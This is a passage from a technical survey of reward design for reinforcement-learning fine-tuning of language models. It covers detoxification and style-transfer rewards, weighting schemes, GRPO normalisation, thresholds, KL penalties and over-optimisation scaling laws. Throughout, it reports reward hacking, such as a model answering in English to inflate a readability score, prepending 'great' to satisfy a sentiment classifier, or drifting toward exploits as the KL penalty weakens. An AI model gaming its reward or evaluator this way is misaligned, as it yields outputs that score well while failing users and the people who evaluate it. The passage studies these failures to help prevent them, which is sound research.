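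In the same comparison, the 2024 model with equal weights ranked last 72% of the time. It flipped more arguments (0.551) than the newer model did after one round (0.422) or before any training (0.404), and it changed the text more. So readers don't simply prefer rewrites that change more of the source and score higher with the classifier. The 2024 model started from a weaker language model, and its edits could be very odd. For example, it replaced the sentence "This is no different" with a claim about compulsory medical screening for women who run for office.

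Changing the question annotators are asked can reverse their preference. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a test with 100 toxic Chinese texts, each with one rewrite that kept the emotional tone and one that was excessively polite. Annotators were asked which rewrite better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity, and they chose the one that kept the tone 79% of the time. This question explicitly mentioned intent, while the 2024 instructions mentioned suitability for a debate, so both results may be accurate.

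Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, asked annotators a more balanced question, which covered both the removal of harm and the preservation of meaning, and also collected their reasons. One model, with no further training, rewrote 60 hostile sentences under two prompts. One prompt marked the harmful words and asked the model to change only those, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence. All 31 annotators judged every pair.

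The whole-sentence rewrite won on 39 sentences and the local edit on 15, with no clear winner on six. People who chose the whole-sentence rewrite mostly said that the local edit left harm behind (36%) or that their choice reduced the toxicity better (29%). When the local edit only removed the swear word from an insult, leaving "You're a waste of space", annotators preferred the whole-sentence rewrite by 25 to 4. People who chose the local edit mostly said that the other version changed too much (42%) or that theirs kept the meaning better (27%). For example, the whole-sentence rewrite turned the accusation "You're a liar and a fraud" into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding, and annotators preferred the local edit by 23 to 8.

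Preferences also varied with the kind of post. Among the 30 sentences that Park classed as strongly harmful, the local edit won 14 and the whole-sentence rewrite won 13. Among the 30 milder ones, the local edit won 1 and the rewrite won 26. Park warns that nobody validated these two classes, so they may not reflect severity. But if preferences vary this much between posts, using a single alpha for all of them is crude.

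### Trade-off or over-optimisation

Most of the differences among the four trained models in the 2024 study reflect a trade-off between appropriateness and preserving meaning. As the weight on similarity falls from 0.6 to 0, readers' ratings for appropriateness rise from 2.70 to 3.77 and their ratings for meaning fall from 4.75 to 2.65. The automatic scores move in the same directions, so they also show the loss of meaning.

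How to classify the model trained on appropriateness alone depends on what its designers intended, as it does for any model whose reward leaves out meaning. The model's rewrites were the most appropriate according to both readers and the classifier.

The model with equal weights is the best candidate for over-optimisation. In the 2026 test, its flipped share was 0.222 higher than the starting model's and its BERTScore 0.183 lower, so the average of the two rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.494. Yet readers in 2024 had rated it lower than the starting model on appropriateness (3.15 against 3.22), meaning (3.38 against 4.17) and fluency (3.34 against 3.40). The loss of meaning is again a trade-off, because BERTScore fell too. On appropriateness, however, the classifier registered a large gain that readers did not see.

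That isn't enough to establish over-optimisation. The drop in rated appropriateness is tiny, and in the pairwise comparisons readers ranked the trained model slightly above the starting model (4.01 against 4.32). There are also no human ratings from partway through training, so nobody knows whether quality rose before it fell.

### What a different alpha can change

Changing the weights in a combined score changes which rewrites win, even if the rewrites stay the same. Park scored local edits and whole-sentence rewrites of 30 posts with a weighted sum of BERTScore and toxicity reduction. The local edit won on 26 posts with all the weight on similarity, 10 with equal weights, and 7 with all the weight on toxicity reduction. A report that one method beats another on such a score may therefore, by itself, reflect little more than the choice of weights.

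The effect of the weight during training depends on the task and the starting model. Yu and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$ in their detoxification reward, $\lambda\cdot\text{NonToxic}+\text{Sim}$. This reward ranks rewrites in the same order as the weighted sum above with $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$.

| λ | Equivalent α | Non-toxic | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 92.9% | 84.5 |
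| 3 | 0.25 | 94.3% | 84.0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 96.0% | 82.4 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 95.2% | 82.6 |

Similarity varied by only about two points over the whole range, whereas in the argument study, moving alpha from 0.5 to 0.4 lowered BERTScore by eleven points. The variation may have been smaller partly because replacing a few words is often enough to detoxify a short post. Yu and colleagues had also trained their starting model on human rewrites, so it already preserved meaning well. Similarly, Lai, Toral and Nissim (2021), in *Thank you BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer*, found that a reward for preserving content did little by itself when they trained models to make sentences more or less formal. They suggest this was because the pretrained models already preserved content.

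The order of training can also matter. In *Reinforced Rewards Framework for Text Style Transfer*, Sancheti, Krishna and colleagues (2020) trained a model to make informal sentences formal, using a content reward and a style reward in separate stages. Training on style first gave a BLEU score of 0.286, and 72% of the outputs passed as formal. Reversing the stages with the same weights gave 0.227 and 82%. Also, an alpha of 0.5 doesn't give the two scores equal influence if one varies much more than the other.

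### What no alpha can repair

Alpha can't add information to the reward that neither score contains. When Yu and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 5 to 7, the non-toxic share stopped rising and fell slightly, by five posts out of 671. They suggest that the reward classifier missed subtle toxicity that the separate test classifier caught, so giving the reward classifier more weight couldn't help. The fall could easily be chance, but the reasoning is sound, because a larger weight doesn't make a score more accurate.

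The limitation is strictest when a bad rewrite scores higher than a good one on both measures. Write $s$ and $a$ for the bad rewrite's similarity and appropriateness scores, and $s'$ and $a'$ for the good one's. The difference in reward is

$$\alpha\,(s-s')+(1-\alpha)\,(a-a').$$

If both brackets are positive, the difference is positive for every alpha from 0 to 1, so the bad rewrite always wins.

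This happened, on average, in the 2024 argument study. The model with equal weights beat the human rewrites on the share of arguments flipped (0.827 against 0.773) and on BERTScore (0.471 against 0.391). Readers rated the model lower than the human rewrites on appropriateness (3.15 against 3.60) and slightly lower on meaning (3.38 against 3.48). Ziegenbein and colleagues take the agreement between readers and automatic scores as evidence that their classifiers work. That agreement holds among the four trained models, but not when the comparison includes rewrites that didn't come from training on these scores.

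Liu and colleagues found a cruder example in restaurant reviews. Before they added rewards for fluency and naturalness, their model learned to put a strongly emotional word at the start of a review and leave the rest nearly unchanged. The classifier accepted 95.2% of these outputs, but only 58.4% after the researchers deleted the first word. Another version, with BLEU as the reward for content, just put "great" in front of the sentence about looking for a wedding dress. The result scored 95.2 for similarity on their embedding-based model, compared with 81.9 for changing "first" to "best". Putting more weight on similarity would favour the added word even more, and putting more weight on sentiment would still reward it because the classifier accepts it.

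Rewrites that reverse the original's meaning can score well in the same way. In one of Park's examples, the model replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful" in "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak". The new sentence keeps almost all of the original's words and contains no insult, so it is likely to do well on both scores, but it praises the comment that the writer was criticising.

Automatic scores are also a poor guide for choosing alpha. Ziegenbein and colleagues combined the flipped share, BERTScore and perplexity into one figure, and the model with equal weights scored best, well ahead of the human rewrites. When they combined the readers' three ratings in the same way, that model came last of the six and the human rewrites came first. Perplexity added to this mismatch because it was much lower for this model than for the human rewrites, which readers found more fluent. Liu and colleagues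 found that some weights raised automatic scores without improving human ratings, so they also read samples of the output before choosing.

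## Why equal weights can still favour one reward

Equal weights don't give two scores equal influence on training. GRPO compares rewrites of the same source, so a score that barely differs between them has little effect on which rewrites GRPO reinforces. If similarity ranges from 0.60 to 0.65 across a group of rewrites and appropriateness ranges from 0.10 to 0.90, adding the two scores ranks the rewrites almost entirely by appropriateness.

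Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how large this effect is. With $K$ rewards $R_1,\dots,R_K$, GRPO gives the output $o_g$ the advantage

$$A_g=\frac{\sum_i R_i(o_g)-\operatorname{mean}\big(\sum_i R_i\big)}{\operatorname{std}\big(\sum_i R_i\big)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group of outputs for one source. The advantage is the weight that the output gets in the update. For a large group, its correlation with a single reward is

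$$\operatorname{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\sum_{j\ne i}\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of $R_i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the sum. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{26}$, or about 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward accounts for 96% of the variation in the advantage.

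This gets worse when the rewards conflict. If the same two rewards have a correlation of −0.3, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is −0.10. Outputs that score well on the first reward then tend to get slightly lower advantages, so training pushes that reward down even though both have equal weight in the sum.

The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

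$$A_g^{\text{MO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i(o_g)-\operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\operatorname{std}(R_i)}.$$

With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards. If the two rewards have a correlation of −0.3 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.59 with the advantage. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out the division in the original formula, but this doesn't correct the imbalance because it rescales all the advantages in a group by the same factor.

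### Translation into readable Japanese and Chinese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models with about 3 billion parameters each to translate from English into Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT and jReadability, which estimates how easy a Japanese text is to read. jReadability varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.205 in the untrained Llama model's translations of news, compared with 0.064 for BLEURT. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with its base model's, considering both accuracy and readability.

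| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Normalised | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Normalised | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
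| Qwen | Normalised | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With plain GRPO, Llama sometimes answered in English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. The normalised model's Japanese version of the same sentence scored 0.40 and 0.69, although it contained an error (people were working "from home work"). The English answer scored 0.59 higher for readability and only 0.12 lower on BLEURT.

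Suppose a group contains that English answer and seven copies of the Japanese version. Plain GRPO gives the English answer an advantage of +2.65. Normalising each reward first gives it +2.65 for readability and −2.65 for BLEURT, which cancel. Real translations differ from one another, so the cancellation wouldn't be exact. In this example, normalising removes the incentive to answer in English but doesn't create an incentive to translate.

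The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, which used a different readability score, TRank. Before training, 14.7% of Llama's outputs weren't in Chinese. Plain GRPO raised this to 68.7%, and normalising lowered it to 5.6%. The win rate was 33.2% with plain GRPO and 71.7% with normalising, though penalising output in the wrong language closes most of that gap.

Plain GRPO isn't always harmful. With both Sarashina and Qwen, it beat the base model even though BLEURT fell, so GPT-4o-mini may have weighted the gain in readability more heavily than the loss. Smaller groups also reduced the problem. With two samples per source instead of six, plain GRPO improved Sarashina on both scores.

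The win rates depend on a single judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human ratings. For Qwen, normalised training produced the highest win rate in the table, even though it left BLEURT unchanged and raised readability by only 0.01. The judge must have been responding to something that neither score measured. The case for normalising is strongest with Llama, where answering in English is an obvious failure.

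The conflict was weaker in larger models. Plain GRPO raised readability in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without lowering BLEURT. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain GRPO lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57, while normalised training raised it to 0.62. But the Llama model had a readability score of 0.89 before training, so it may already have been answering in English fairly often.

Balancing two rewards can also leave both almost unchanged. In another experiment, one reward came from a model that tends to prefer long answers, and the other favoured answers close to the length of a reference text. With Qwen, plain GRPO raised the first from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.36, while normalised training ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider it correct to stay near the base model when two important rewards conflict, but this means paying for a training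 run that changes very little.

### Correlated rewards and later variants

Designers who want one reward to count more have to apply the weights after normalising, because normalising cancels any constant multiplier applied before it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, combine the rewards in this way and then normalise the advantages again across the whole batch. They argue that plain GRPO discards information. Suppose a group has two outputs, scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and one output fails both. GRPO gives the other output the same advantage whether it passes one or both. Normalising each reward first makes the advantage for passing both twice that for passing one. Their method mostly did better than GRPO in tests on calling software tools, maths and coding.

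If some rewards overlap in what they measure, the quality they share gets more influence than the others, even when each reward is normalised separately. Suppose a designer adds two similarity scores with a correlation of 0.9 to an unrelated politeness score. The sum effectively counts similarity twice, so after normalising, each similarity score has a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, compared with 0.46 for the politeness score. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the correlations between rewards before adding them. It also compresses extreme values, because one outlier can otherwise account for most of a group's update.

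*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of rewards but divides it by a figure based on the correlations between the rewards, instead of by the standard deviation. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed all the tests on 24.1% of programming problems, compared with 15.8% for GRPO and 16.2% for GDPO. But the new divisor scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so the most variable reward still determines how the outputs rank.

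Equal influence can also dilute the reward that matters most. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes four attempts based on GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline. One ran out of memory, so the comparison is rough. The account attributes the results of two others to dilution of the main reward, and recommends giving credit for secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

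### Products, harmonic means and thresholds

A sum lets a high score on one measure make up for a very low score on another. Other formulas limit this, and the table compares three of them with the plain average. It uses the invented rewrites of the plastic-bottle post, including the compromise ("Only a fool would ban plastic bottles...") that no weighted sum ranks first.

| Rewrite | Similarity | Appropriateness | Average | Product | Harmonic mean | Threshold |
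|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely edited insult | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Compromise | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.32 | **0.64** | 0.59 |
| Sensible rewrite | 0.60 | 0.75 | **0.68** | **0.45** | 0.63 | **0.68** |
| Empty remark | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The product $R_cR_s$, where $R_c$ is the content score and $R_s$ the style score, is low whenever either score is low. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a product of content, style and fluency scores to evaluate systems that turn negative reviews into positive ones and vice versa. One system scored 75.2 for content, 96.4 for style and 58.6 for fluency, all out of 100. Another, a language model with no prompt, was more fluent but preserved much less of the content, scoring 37.4, 94.8 and 97.6. Both systems' scores average about 77, but the product, calculated for each sentence and then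 averaged, was 46.1 for the first and 33.6 for the second.

Doubling one of the scores for every output doubles every product, which makes no difference to GRPO. The scores therefore don't have to be on the same scale, although the one that varies most in proportion to its size still has the most influence. The scores must not be negative, because two negative scores multiply to a positive reward. Rescaled BERTScore is sometimes negative.

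Luo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, used a weighted harmonic mean,

$$R=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{R_c\,R_s}{\beta^2R_c+R_s},$$

with $\beta=0.5$, which makes content count more than style. They trained one model to change the style and another to change it back. The content score was the probability that the second model would recover the source from the rewrite. In the table, this formula puts the compromise first. A harmonic mean can therefore favour moderate rewrites that a weighted sum would always pass over.

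On restaurant reviews, the model trained with the harmonic mean changed the sentiment 85.6% of the time and scored 55.2 on BLEU against human rewrites. The best earlier system reached 95.4% and scored 44.5. The new model was also trained differently in other ways, so the harmonic mean may not explain the improvement.

A threshold makes one reward depend on another. In *GDPO*, the rule amounts to

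$$\tilde r_k=r_k\cdot\mathbf{1}[r_l\ge t],$$

where $t$ is the minimum score required on $r_l$, and the last factor is 1 if $r_l$ reaches it and 0 if not. In the table, appropriateness counts only if similarity is at least 0.5, and the result is averaged with similarity. This puts the empty remark far below the rest.

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn, and halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. A threshold that rewarded short answers only if they were correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on a hard maths competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

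For rewriting, the same rule could stop a model from earning credit for politeness when it discards the point of the post. But under GRPO, a hard threshold can also reinforce a bad rewrite. If the four rewrites in the table form a group, the barely edited insult gets an advantage of −0.90 with the plain average and +0.34 with the threshold. The threshold cuts the empty remark's score, which lowers the group's mean so much that the insult is above average, and training reinforces it.

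A softer threshold reduces the reward in proportion to the shortfall. In *RLDE* (2026), which describes a document-editing system, the penalty is twice the amount by which similarity falls below 0.85. An edit with a similarity of 0.80 loses 0.10, and one with 0.90 loses nothing. This sets a soft minimum for similarity without rewarding the model for leaving more of the text unchanged than necessary.

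### Weights from classifier gradients

Weights can also change from one output to the next. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a model to continue a four-word prompt in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. A classifier scored each style. They calculated how strongly each classifier's loss would respond to a change in its output, and used its share of the total as its weight:

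$$R=\sum_i w_i\,d_i(x),\qquad w_i=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{d_i(x)}\mathcal L_i\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert\nabla_{d_j(x)}\mathcal L_j\rVert}.$$

Here $d_i(x)$ is the classifier's output for text $x$ and $\mathcal L_i$ is its loss for the desired style. For a classifier with two labels, the size of this gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the desired style. If the desired styles are informal and negative, and a text has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for them, the weights are 0.14 and 0.86. With these probabilities as scores, the reward is 0.47, which is lower than the plain average of 0.65 because the weaker style gets more weight.

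The paper also gives a second formula, in which the score is $1-p$ and its sign is positive only if $p$ is above 0.5. Taken literally, with a fixed weight, that reward is highest when $p$ is just above 0.5 and shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. It would remove the incentive to push a rewrite from 0.95 to 0.99 but also favour borderline rewrites.

With these changing weights, 60.3% of the continuations had both styles, compared with 38.5% for a plain sum of probabilities. A simpler reward, +1 if the classifier accepts the style and −1 if it doesn't, reached 56.8%. These percentages come from the same classifiers that supplied the rewards. Human annotators also preferred the changing weights to a sum of raw classifier outputs, but the task had no source text, so it didn't test whether the model preserved meaning.

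### Differences between sources and noise within a group

Some source texts are easier to rewrite than others. Changing the sentiment of a review may take only a word or two, so nearly every attempt scores well. Deng and colleagues corrected for this in 2022 by standardising the rewards for each source, as GRPO does. Their policy wrote short prompts for a fixed language model, which rewrote the reviews. Without the correction, training collapsed easily until they adjusted the reward's scale by hand. But they standardised the sum of the content and style scores, so the correction made sources comparable without balancing the two scores.

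Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when a reward hardly varies. Suppose that, across eight rewrites, the similarity scores have a standard deviation of 0.002, nearly all of it noise, and the appropriateness scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. In a plain sum, the noise has almost no effect. If each score is normalised first and the two are uncorrelated, similarity accounts for half the variation in the advantage. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues saw the reward's variation collapse late in their translation training, and they added 0.0001 to the standard deviation to limit this amplification, but that would barely change a standard deviation of 0.002.

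Even when rewards aren't normalised separately, a tiny reward can dominate training if every attempt in a group gets the same main reward. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text simulation. Success earned 10 points, and the models got a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonuses differed, and dividing by the standard deviation magnified those differences. By the end of training, the models predicted almost perfectly but almost never completed the tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth made no difference, because the division cancelled the cut. When the division was removed, the models succeeded as often as those trained without the bonus.

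The division can use a fixed standard deviation instead, so that small differences stay small. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with statistics from an earlier set of translations. The method also prevented reward hacking and did only slightly worse than normalising within each group. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes measuring the statistics on the starting model's outputs before training. But these statistics vary with the kind of text. In the untrained Llama model's translations, readability averaged 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media.

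None of these methods helps when both scores share a flaw, because a bad rewrite that beats a good one on both scores will still win, however the scores are normalised or alpha is set. The English answers lost their advantage only because BLEURT rated them below the Japanese translations. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which applied Ichihara and colleagues' method to translation between Japanese and English, reports that its main metric, MetricX-24, penalised explanations added to a translation fairly lightly. Combining it with another metric that does the same would not fix that flaw, even if the two were evenly balanced.

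## Keeping the model close to its starting point

Designers can limit the damage from a flaw that every score shares by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, even if they don't know what the flaw is. Pang and colleagues point out that this keeps the policy away from text unlike the scorer's training data. Designers usually do this with a penalty based on KL divergence, like the one Ziegenbein and colleagues subtracted from their reward for rewriting arguments.

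### KL divergence and the penalty

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a policy $\pi$, a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a source $x$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. The logarithm compares an output's probability under the two policies, and the sum averages this comparison over the current policy's outputs. The result is 0 if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats.

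Suppose the reference policy returns a hostile post unchanged about half the time and writes one particular polite version about half the time. A policy that always writes the polite version has a divergence from the reference of about log 2, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always writes a slogan that had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference has a divergence of 13.8 nats. Making a very rare output routine therefore raises the divergence far more than dropping a common one.

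Training with the penalty tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward before the penalty and $\beta$ is the price of each nat. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so programs estimate the divergence from the sampled outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual method. The program compares each token's log-probability under the two models and charges $\beta$ times the difference at that token, while the score for the whole text arrives at the end.

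A value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Pang and colleagues used 0.1 in one translation experiment and cite another group that used 0.001. GRPO usually standardises the rewards before applying the penalty, which changes their scale. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a coefficient of 0.04 restrains the policy roughly as much as 0.002 would on the raw scores.

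### The best policy under the penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a fixed source, both terms fit into one sum:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a distribution

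$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy. The first is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

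The best policy's probabilities are therefore the reference policy's probabilities, each multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy can produce three rewrites of a post. The good one has a probability of 0.60, a proxy score of 0.70 and a true value of 1. A near-copy has a probability of 0.39, a score of 0.60 and a true value of 0.3. An exploit, perhaps a string of courteous phrases, has a probability of 0.01, a score of 0.95 and a true value of 0. The table gives the best policy at three values of $\beta$.

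| Policy | Good rewrite | Near-copy | Exploit | Mean proxy score | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0 |
| β = 0.2 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| β = 0.1 | 69% | 17% | 14% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| β = 0.05 | 28% | 2% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.29 | 2.66 |

As $\beta$ falls, the policy improves at first, mainly because good rewrites replace near-copies. As $\beta$ falls further, the exploit replaces both. The mean proxy score in the table rises throughout, so someone choosing $\beta$ by that score would choose the worst policy.

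The change from 14% to 69% is so abrupt because $\beta$ is in an exponent. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, gives the rule that the odds of one output over another are their starting odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the first output's reward minus the second's. The exploit scores 0.25 more than the good rewrite, which multiplies its odds over that rewrite by 3.5 at $\beta=0.2$, by 12 at 0.1 and by 148 at 0.05.

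An exploit's rarity in the starting model gives limited protection. In this example, the exploit overtakes the good rewrite once $\beta$ drops below about 0.061. If the exploit's starting probability were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, it would overtake once $\beta$ dropped below about 0.019. Making the exploit ten thousand times rarer therefore reduces the penalty needed to prevent this only by a factor of about three.

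### Curves that rise and fall

Real training produces a similar rise and fall. Gao and colleagues, who let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, also fitted formulas to how its score changes with divergence. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and $R$ for the gain in the true score. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning with PPO they found

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

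The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$, and the other method's curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, where the divergence is 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so 4 nats corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. The gain returns to zero at 16 nats, which would require picking the best of about 24 million outputs, so few people using best-of-n would see the whole fall.

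The true scores came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Each proxy learned from up to 90,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less well supported, and they say it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

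Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality peaked at a higher level and at a greater divergence. The size of the policy mattered less. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same, though two sizes are limited evidence for a general pattern.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in a separate experiment. At any given divergence from the starting model, a larger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the true score. The penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

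The penalty is still useful. In the three-rewrite example, stopping at 0.05 nats instead of 2.66 gives a much better result. But the designer needs another measure to know where to stop, which is one reason Pang and colleagues call $\beta$ hard to tune.

An ordinary value of $\beta$ is not always enough to prevent reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training 8-billion-parameter policies against a judge model that answered without reasoning first, using penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as well as no penalty. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in all of the policies.

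KL divergence is also a crude measure of how strongly training has optimised the model. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that are unrelated to the reward but still increase the divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour and add little. A limit that is safe for one method may therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

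### Training without a reward model

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If people prefer output $y_w$ to output $y_l$ for the same source, only the difference between their rewards matters, and $Z$ cancels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss for one comparison is

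$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the other.

Over-optimisation occurs even when there is no explicit score to exploit, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human ones. As the allowed divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With loose penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

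Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rates is better established than the exact equation for it.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, one of the methods. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size had a weak effect. In DPO, though, the model being trained also serves as the reward model, so a larger model improves both.

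Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely the change in an output's probability followed its length. Smaller models relied on length more, and so did models of every size when the penalty was tighter. The researchers suggest that a model that can change only a little learns the simplest feature that correlates with preference. If so, a strict penalty may make the model more dependent on a crude cue such as length, even though it limits the total change.

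### How much divergence the data can support

The better the proxy, the further a policy can safely move, and more training data should improve the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the two are related. In their model, the true quality of possible outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The proxy learns from $M$ comparisons, and the policy may diverge by at most $K$ nats. The average gain in true quality, $\Delta$, then satisfies

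$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. A budget of $K$ nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ outputs, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The second limit comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the proxy has no information about the rest.

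With 10,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, the data limit is 5.3 nats and the maximum gain is 3.3 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 7.6 nats and the maximum gain to 3.9 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A larger budget can't raise the maximum gain, and it risks over-optimisation.

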